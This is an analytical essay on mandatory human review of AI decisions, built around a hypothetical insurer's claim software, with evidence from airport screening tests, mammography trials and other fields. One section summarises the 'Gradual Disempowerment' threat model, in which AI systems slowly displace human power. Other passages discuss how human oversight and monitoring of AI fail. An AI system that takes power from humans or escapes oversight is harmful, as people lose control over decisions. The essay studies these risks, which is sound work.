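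An officer who learns to recognise bad fakes can get a high score without becoming any better at finding bombs. The insurer would have the same problem if its planted claims had unusually tidy files. It could check for this by asking reviewers afterwards to pick out the planted claims from a mix of real and planted ones. If they can do it without reading the medical evidence, their scores don't show how well they review real claims.

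TSA also failed to collect all of its scores. Nearly 14 percent of airports reported none in fiscal year 2013, partly because new X-ray machines couldn't run the software that plants the images. GAO asked TSA to make airports report complete results, and later recorded that TSA had done so.

### Testers whom everyone recognises

TSA and its auditors also send undercover testers through checkpoints with fake weapons. In 2015, ABC News reported that testers from the Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, officers stopped a tester who had set off an alarm, patted him down and missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

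Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* reports that the department's inspector general told Congress the testers were auditors without specialised training. He also said that after 115 audits over eleven years, and billions of dollars spent on technology, his office's tests of certain systems showed no improvement. The 67 successes suggest that years of testing hadn't fixed the checkpoints. They don't mean that 96 percent of real weapons get through, because the testers were trying to beat the system, while most people who bring a banned item to an airport have forgotten about it.

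Officers did better in TSA's own local tests. In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports, and officers did worse than they had with local staff. One likely reason is that officers recognised the local testers. Staff at 7 of the 10 airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding anonymous people to play passengers, and some used new recruits or employees of other government agencies.

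The problem continued at airports described in a later GAO report, *Aviation Security* (2019). At one, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during testing. At another, an officer said colleagues often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag. From October 2016 to March 2018, officers detected fewer threats at checkpoints when testers came from headquarters than when local staff ran the tests.

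TSA's inspection office, which runs separate tests, does more to keep its tests a surprise. Its testers tell the airport's security director only just before they start. They test several checkpoints at the same time and leave after the first round, because officers warn each other once they know a test is under way. The office also chooses airports at random and excludes results from officers who have seen the same fake weapon before.

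The insurer's claims manager shouldn't run the tests if his own performance review depends on the results. TSA found a partial solution to this conflict of interest in 2018, when it began to judge airport directors partly on whether their local results were close to those from headquarters. This gives a director a reason to run honest tests, even if the scores are low. A regulator could likewise plant a few errors of its own at the insurer and compare the catch rate with the one from the insurer's tests.

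An organisation can find a weakness and still not fix it. TSA set up a process in 2015 to deal with serious vulnerabilities, and its inspection office submitted nine that it had found in covert tests. By September 2018, TSA hadn't formally resolved any of them through this process, and it still hadn't when GAO (2019) testified to Congress in June 2019. In some cases, TSA had taken up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. TSA did require officers who failed certain covert tests to retrain before they went back to work, but retraining can't fix a bad procedure or a machine that misses explosives.

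### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear plants do much better in their tests. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors design attacks with help from active-duty special operations troops, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. A mock attack force then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor, while the plant's guards try to stop it. A second group of guards stays out of the exercise to protect the plant.

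The NRC ran 33 of these exercises in 2025 and judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. It has found zero to two ineffective exercises a year since 2018. POWER, an energy trade magazine, reported one failure in 23 exercises in 2014 and compared this favourably with TSA's results. The failure rate has been low for more than a decade but has not clearly fallen.

Nuclear guards may be better prepared than airport officers, who screen huge numbers of harmless people. But the guards also know the test is coming. Before the mock attack, inspectors walk around the site, hold briefings and rehearse scenarios with staff on a model of the plant. The exercise shows whether the guards can defend the plant when they expect an attack, but it shows less about how they would perform on an ordinary night shift.

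The NRC plans to make the plants more responsible for testing themselves. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, it intends to have its inspectors observe a single exercise that each plant conducts. This will save money, but TSA's local tests overstated how well its officers performed, and a plant that designs its own mock attack has a reason to choose one it can defeat.

### Radiologists, medical devices and banks

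In Britain, people who read mammograms for the national screening programme take a test called PERFORMS, which uses difficult images whose outcomes are known. In a 2023 study by Yan Chen and colleagues, 552 readers judged two sets of these images. On average, they found 90 percent of the cancers and cleared 76 percent of the images without cancer. Readers can see which cancers they missed, which they might otherwise not learn for years.

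Test scores can differ from ordinary performance, though. In 2008, David Gur and colleagues found that nine American radiologists did better when reading images in the clinic than when reading the same kind of images in a laboratory, perhaps partly because a missed cancer in the laboratory harmed nobody. A reviewer at the insurer might take a simulated claim less seriously than a real one, or more seriously if her licence depended on the result.

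User tests of medical devices are probably the closest model for testing a process before anyone relies on it. The US Food and Drug Administration expects manufacturers of devices such as infusion pumps to watch intended users carry out the tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm. Its guidance recommends at least 15 people from each group of users, for example 15 nurses and 15 patients. If several nurses enter the wrong dose because two buttons look alike, the manufacturer can change the buttons and test again rather than blame the nurses.

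Testing 15 people is enough to reveal most common problems but not to prove that a rare one is absent. Even if all 15 complete a task correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An insurer that tested its claims software on 15 reviewers might discover that the screen hides the medical record, but it couldn't conclude that reviewers would almost never miss a wrongful denial.

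Banks and other financial firms face a broader kind of test under DORA, an EU law on digital resilience that has applied since January 2025. The firms that authorities select must undergo simulated attacks on their live systems, based on intelligence about real threats. Only a few people at the firm know about the test in advance. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the test together, and the firm must draw up a plan to fix the weaknesses. This covers most of the steps the insurer would need, including secrecy beforehand and repair afterwards, but outsiders can't see whether firms do better in their second test than in their first.

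### Fake phishing emails

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues reported on ten such campaigns, which ran over eight months and involved more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health. The failure rate was only 1.7 percent lower among employees who received training than among those who didn't. Many people spent less than a minute on the lesson.

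The choice of email made a much bigger difference. Fewer than 2 percent of employees fell for the least convincing message, and almost 31 percent fell for the most convincing one. A security team could therefore report a large improvement just by sending less convincing emails. A claims manager could do the same by planting errors that were easier to spot each year. To prevent this, testers should reuse some errors of known difficulty with reviewers who haven't seen them.

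This study gives reason not to expect much from feedback alone. But checking recommendations is the whole job of the insurer's reviewers, whereas a nurse who opens an email is trying to get on with something else. Reviewers would also see planted errors every few days and might lose a bonus or their licence for missing too many.

### Who gets to see the results

Airports have good reason to keep test results secret, since the results could show terrorists which weapons get through. But secrecy can keep the results from the people who need them. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security classified a key finding from its inspector general's airport tests as top secret and restricted it to 13 people. None of them was in TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. In March 2026, about four months after the final report, the inspector general was still waiting to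 hear whether TSA agreed with his recommendations.

The NRC keeps the details of its mock attacks secret but publishes the number of failures each year. A similar arrangement would suit the insurer. It has to hide which claims are planted, and it might also want to hide which false claims its reviewers miss, because fraudsters could exploit that. Publishing only the overall catch rate and false-override rate would help fraudsters little, and patients could use those rates to judge how reliable a reviewer's sign-off is.

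Publishing these figures would also give an insurer a stronger reason to plant errors that are easy to catch. The regulator would therefore have to build the planted claims itself, or at least check a sample of them, and use the same ones at several insurers, because an insurer could otherwise get the best score just by having the easiest test.

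## What mandatory review costs, and the alternatives to it

Careful review of all 10,000 claims costs the insurer $100,000 a month and reduces wrong decisions by only 65, because reviewers also make mistakes. That is about $1,540 for each wrong decision avoided.

### Reviewing only the doubtful claims

Suppose the software also gives a confidence score for each recommendation, and the 1,500 claims with the lowest scores contain 60 percent of its errors, or 300. Reviewing only these claims takes 250 hours. If the reviewers do as well as usual, they correct 210 errors and introduce 36.

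| Claims reviewed | Monthly cost | Errors corrected | Errors created | Net errors avoided | Cost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | $100,000 | 350 | 285 | 65 | $1,540 |
| The 1,500 least certain | $15,000 | 210 | 36 | 174 | $86 |
| The other 8,500 | $85,000 | 140 | 249 | −109 | None avoided |

With these catch and false-override rates, review reduces mistakes only where more than about 4.1 percent of recommendations are wrong. The software is wrong on about 2.4 percent of the other 8,500 claims, so reviewing them adds more mistakes than it removes.

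This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing an error does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as wrongly changing a correct recommendation, reviewing the other 8,500 claims reduces harm too, though the $85,000 spent on it might do more good elsewhere. A legislature that cares mostly about untreated patients could reasonably require a human for every denial and let software approve claims alone, as California does.

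The $86 figure also depends on reviewers doing as well on the doubtful claims as on the rest, but claims that are hard for the software may also be hard for a person. If reviewers caught only half the errors in those 1,500 claims and wrongly changed 10 percent of the correct recommendations, they would prevent a net 30 errors, at a cost of $500 per error prevented.

The certainty scores also have to predict accuracy. If they were unrelated to it, the 1,500 claims would contain only 75 errors, and avoiding each one would again cost about $1,540. Selective review avoids more errors than full review only if those claims contain at least 30 percent of all errors. The insurer can check this by having doctors recheck a random sample of high-scoring claims and another of low-scoring claims.

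Reviewing only low-certainty recommendations works worst when the software is wrong with high certainty. Suppose the software uses an old version of the policy, which excluded a cancer drug that the insurer now covers. It would recommend denying every request for the drug, all with high certainty, so no reviewer would see them.

A risk score can miss many cancers in breast screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the newer version of one program gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening found, but to only 44.5 percent of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The older version did about equally well on interval cancers. Some of these probably weren't visible on the mammogram, so a radiologist might have missed them too. But if radiologists saw only the images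 with the highest score, they would have no chance of finding the cancers that scored lower.

### Fewer readers for Swedish mammograms

The Swedish MASAI trial tested letting software take over part of the work of a required human. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, the trial's software sent images with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two. It also gave the radiologists advice on the images. About 90 percent of examinations went to one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

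*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 percent less reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups.

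Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes, which suggests finding them was useful. The number of interval cancers, a better measure of what the radiologists missed, was 12 percent lower with the software. This difference could have been due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether the new arrangement was no worse.

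The trial is good evidence that most images don't need a second radiologist when software helps the first. It doesn't show that software can work alone, because at least one radiologist still read every image. It also doesn't separate the benefit of the software's advice from the benefit of using a second radiologist only for high-risk images.

Results from Denmark and Germany are similar, although neither study was randomised. In Denmark, detection with AI rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, while reading work fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that Germany requires two independent radiologists and that screening programmes are short of them. A programme that must use a human reviewer therefore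 pays her salary and may also take her away from other patients.

### One pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly a large airliner alone during cruise while the other sleeps. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

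One reason is that two pilots check each other's decisions. In a simulator test, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they went through the options together. A second pilot also notices if the first falls ill, which took about 90 seconds on average in one simulation. Zon and Roelen found that sensors aren't yet as good at this, especially when a pilot is only partly incapacitated.

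The second pilot can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after being woken, so the test procedure kept the returning pilot out of decisions for 15 minutes. Most participants had trouble following that rule. The pilot flying also can't leave the seat to use the toilet for up to two and a half hours.

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, say their nine days of simulator trials had too few participants to estimate how often any problem would occur. The manufacturers hadn't supplied details of some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot. The study therefore doesn't show that single-pilot cruise would cause more accidents, but EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the second pilot. It then paused work on new rules until cockpit systems could match the safety of two pilots, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot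 Ops*.

The savings are also uncertain. Zon and Roelen expected airlines to pay for new equipment and training, and didn't expect an economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

### Two people on every freight train

A 2024 rule from the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) requires trains to have at least two crew members unless one would be at least as safe. The FRA requires this without clear evidence of how many accidents the second person prevents. The Eleventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the rule in August.

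The FRA has repeatedly changed its position on crew size. It proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, partly because of an oil-train collision in North Dakota. According to the court's opinion on FindLaw, a multi-person crew had helped keep the resulting fire under control. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*, whose headline misstates the 2026 ruling, reports that the FRA withdrew the proposal in 2019. Its head at the time cited a study, commissioned by the railroads' trade association, that found no concrete evidence that two-person crews were safer. FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size* explains that another appeals court rejected the withdrawal because the FRA hadn't followed the proper procedure. The agency revived the proposal in 2022, when its new head argued that longer trains needed crews sized to match.

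Opponents still say there is no good evidence for the rule. National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person crews have been operating safely. When the transport secretary announced the rule, METRO Magazine quoted him as saying that "common sense" called for two people on a train that might be three miles long. That is a reasonable argument about emergencies, since one person can't both drive the train and walk back to inspect it. But serious accidents are rare, so records of ordinary journeys may never show whether one person is as safe as two. The result therefore depends on who has the burden of proof, which here falls on the railroads.

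The pilot study and the train rule concern a second person working beside the first, not one who checks an AI's recommendations. They are more relevant to jobs where a reviewer also acts in an emergency than to the insurer's claims.

### If institutions stop needing people

A legislature might want to keep people involved in decisions even if software would decide more accurately without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and wage-earning customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order to attack protesters. They give the example of states that live off oil revenue instead of taxes, where rulers can ignore citizens more easily because the state depends on them less.

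If AI systems did most of this work, the people in charge would have less reason to keep everyone else healthy, educated or content. This could happen without any AI rebelling, because companies and governments would keep choosing the cheaper or more capable option. Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to reinforce each other, since companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence the laws and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them. Eventually, people might be unable to change course or even get what they need to survive.

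The same argument applies on a small scale at the insurer. If a new chief executive ordered staff to deny every expensive cancer drug, hoping that few patients would appeal, one of the 12 reviewers might refuse, resign or call a journalist, whereas software would immediately apply the order to every claim. The accuracy formula does not count this protection. A reviewer who adds a few mistakes in an ordinary month could still be worth her salary if she would stop a decision like that.

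This is a good reason to keep some people who understand the claims and can refuse to process them, but it doesn't require a person for every claim. Two full-time reviewers could handle the 1,500 doubtful claims and might also notice the order. But they would be easier to replace or intimidate than 12, and they might miss the order if the software denied the drugs with high certainty.

A law that requires reviewers also creates a weaker kind of dependence than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. The insurer would need its reviewers only because the law required them, and it could lobby to change the law. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to protect people's economic position makes them more dependent on the state, which may itself need them less and less. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

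*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for much of their work, people would keep their influence without any special law. And retired people live comfortably even though nobody needs their labour, because the law protects their pensions and property. But working voters have a reason to defend those protections because they expect to retire too, and it isn't clear who would defend them if hardly anyone worked.

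The forum post *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* considers it unlikely that all humans would lose power, but quite plausible that a small group would gain far too much. It prefers giving everyone an AI representative that advises them and pursues their interests. At the insurer, a patient's AI representative could compare a denial with the policy and file an appeal within minutes. One commenter worries that ordinary people would get weak models while governments ran thousands of stronger ones. The insurer might have the same advantage over its patients.

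### Empty jobs, faster rivals and too many actions

A reviewer can't resist a bad order that she doesn't notice. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. It notes that the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that one did. A doctor who signs a denial every 1.2 seconds does little to protect patients from either a software error or a ruthless chief executive. Reviewers therefore need time, information and authority to guard against disempowerment, just as they do to catch errors.

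Competition is a more serious problem in some industries than in others. Kulveit and colleagues share Patel's worry that companies with strict human oversight will lose to rivals without it. But if California requires a clinician for every denial, every insurer bound by that law has to pay for one. Companies that trade shares or design chips compete with firms in other countries, so a national rule could move the work abroad. Armies have the strongest incentive to remove people, because no regulator can impose the same rule on both sides in a war.

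Speed and volume are harder to deal with, even if every competitor follows the rule. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems will do too much work too quickly for people to oversee closely. Experienced users of Claude Code already let it act without asking in many of their sessions. If the insurer's agent asked for permission 12 times per claim and a reviewer spent 10 minutes on each request, the approvals would take 20,000 hours a month and cost $1.2 million. At 30 seconds per request they would cost $60,000, but the reviewer would be skimming. The rule can work only if it is limited to a few consequential actions, as Schulman suggested.

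Palmer (2026), in *The red flag for AI*, compares universal review to a British law of 1865 that made a man with a red flag walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, would rather test systems before use, monitor them while they run and install "circuit breakers" that stop them when something goes wrong. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a car without a flag-carrier still had a human driver. Palmer would still keep a human involved in the small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual, which surely includes denials of important medical treatment.

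He also suggests having a different AI model check the first one's work. This would cost far less than human review and might catch many errors. But both models might get the same policy clause wrong, and the insurer couldn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation until it had tested how often they made the same mistakes.

### Justifying the system before using it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) proposes that an agency first decide whether it should use the software at all. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people usually can't provide the protection these policies promise, and that the promise makes it easier for agencies to adopt bad software.

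One of his examples is a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but senior officials had chosen to give them that system.

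In another case, Wisconsin's highest court let judges use software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can't improve sentences without changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it can't change any.

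He proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency must first justify in writing both the software and any human role in using it. He would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, he considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm counts as trustworthy only if it is transparent and has passed rigorous tests for the task, with stricter tests where mistakes do more harm.

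| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only humans, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only humans |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only humans, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must show that the combination improves decisions. Researchers would test the combination with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use the software, and the agency would keep monitoring the results afterwards. In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the agency's report before the agency can use the software. Green models this requirement on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the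 council's approval for surveillance technology.

The insurer could let software decide whether a patient's policy was in force on the day of treatment, since that takes little discretion. A doctor should decide whether an unusual heart condition justifies an earlier operation, since that takes much more discretion, and should use software only if tests have shown that it helps.

This approach makes the people who choose the software answer for it, and it could stop a bad system before it harms anyone. But Green designed it for governments, and a private insurer has no council to approve its plans, so a regulator would have to approve them. Approval can also go out of date when the provider updates the software. Green is probably also too pessimistic about reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues later found that people often improve on software when they are better at the task than it is. Green's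 tests would identify those cases, which is a good argument for running them before the legislature decides whether to require a reviewer.

### Waiting for someone to appeal

The insurer could also let the software decide and provide a reviewer only when a patient appeals, much as Colorado does for decisions its law covers. Suppose the software denies 2,000 claims a month, 300 of them wrongly, and also wrongly approves 200. If 20 percent of the wrongly denied patients and 5 percent of the correctly denied patients appeal, the insurer gets 145 appeals, which cost $4,350 to review at half an hour each. If reviewers catch errors and wrongly override correct decisions at the usual rates, they would correct 42 denials and wrongly reverse about three. That would leave about 39 fewer errors, at a cost of about $110 each.

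That is nearly as cheap as reviewing the doubtful claims, but 258 patients would still go without treatment their policies cover, and nobody would appeal the 200 wrongful approvals. If patients appealed only 0.2 percent of denials, as the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege they do, appeals would correct fewer than one wrongful denial a month.

Green objects that appeals rely on people to seek help after a decision has already harmed them, and many don't know how or can't afford to. Better explanations, automatic notices and the AI representatives suggested in the forum post might help, but none of these would undo the harm if a tumour grew while the patient waited. Appeals are therefore better suited to a disputed $40 bill, which the insurer can refund a week later with interest.

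### Checking samples and totals

Reviewers can also check the whole system for problems instead of trying to correct each claim. Suppose they recheck 500 randomly chosen claims a month, for $5,000. When the software is right 95 percent of the time, they would object to about 32 recommendations, including some that were correct. If an update doubled the error rate to 10 percent, they would object to about 49, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. The insurer could then switch the software off until someone found the cause.

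Random sampling is a poor way to find rare problems. If the software wrongly denied one drug to 20 patients a month, the sample would contain only one of them on average, and a single error wouldn't stand out. Looking at the totals might work better, because the refusal rate for that drug would jump to 100 percent. Totals can also show whether the software refuses back surgery more often for women than men.

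Monitoring works even when decisions are made too quickly for a person to approve each one, and it can catch errors the software makes with high certainty, which selective review misses. But it detects a problem only after errors have affected people. With a monthly check, an update that doubled the error rate could cause about 500 additional wrong decisions before anyone noticed.

### Making the insurer pay

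Instead of requiring a human reviewer, a legislature could make the insurer pay for every wrongful denial, even if the insurer had been careful. Under this rule, known as strict liability, the insurer could choose whether to improve its software, hire reviewers or pay damages. Britain will place a comparable responsibility on the companies behind self-driving cars.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every wrong recommendation is a wrongful denial and that reviewers create no new errors. Reviewing one of the 1,500 doubtful claims costs $10 and has a 14 percent chance of preventing a wrongful denial, so review saves the insurer money if a wrongful denial costs it more than about $71. For the other 8,500 claims, the chance is about 1.6 percent, so a wrongful denial would have to cost the insurer more than about $607.

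If courts awarded an average of $5,000 and every victim collected, the insurer would review all its claims. But if only one victim in ten sued and won, a wrongful denial would cost the insurer $500 on average. It would then review the doubtful claims and leave the rest to the software.

Strict liability gives companies the right incentives only if victims can discover the mistake, prove it and collect compensation. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software misread her CV, and a small company may go bankrupt before it has paid everyone. Compensation also can't undo a patient's death. Where these problems are serious, a legislature has more reason to require checks before a decision takes effect.

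### Which decisions need which arrangement

These arrangements suit different decisions, and an organisation can combine several of them.

| Arrangement | Stakes | Reversibility | Volume and speed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides every case | High | Hard or impossible to reverse | Few cases, with time to think | Denying cancer treatment |
| A human decides the doubtful cases | Moderate | Usually reversible | Many cases that can wait in a queue | Denying physiotherapy |
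| Public approval before use | High, or many people affected | Most useful if harm is hard to reverse | Any | Software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits |
| Appeal on request | Low to moderate | Quickly reversible | Many cases | A disputed $40 bill |
| Sampling and monitoring | Low in each case | Reversible, or the system can stop in time | Very many or very fast | Approving routine claims |
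| Strict liability | Any harm that money can repair | Compensation is possible | Any | Charging a patient too much |

The insurer could review its 1,500 doubtful claims, recheck 500 random ones and hear 145 appeals for about $24,000 a month, roughly a quarter of the cost of reviewing everything. It could then spend some of the savings on having a doctor decide every denial of cancer treatment, regardless of the software's confidence level. The right mix depends on facts the insurer would have to measure, especially how many serious errors the software makes at high confidence levels.

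The hardest decisions are irreversible and too fast for anyone to review, such as whether to fire a defensive weapon at a missile seconds away. Appeals and compensation come too late for anyone the weapon kills by mistake, and monitoring may reveal a pattern of errors only after several deaths. People have to make the important decisions earlier, by testing the weapon and limiting where and when it may fire. If they can't find limits that make it safe enough, they shouldn't let it fire automatically.
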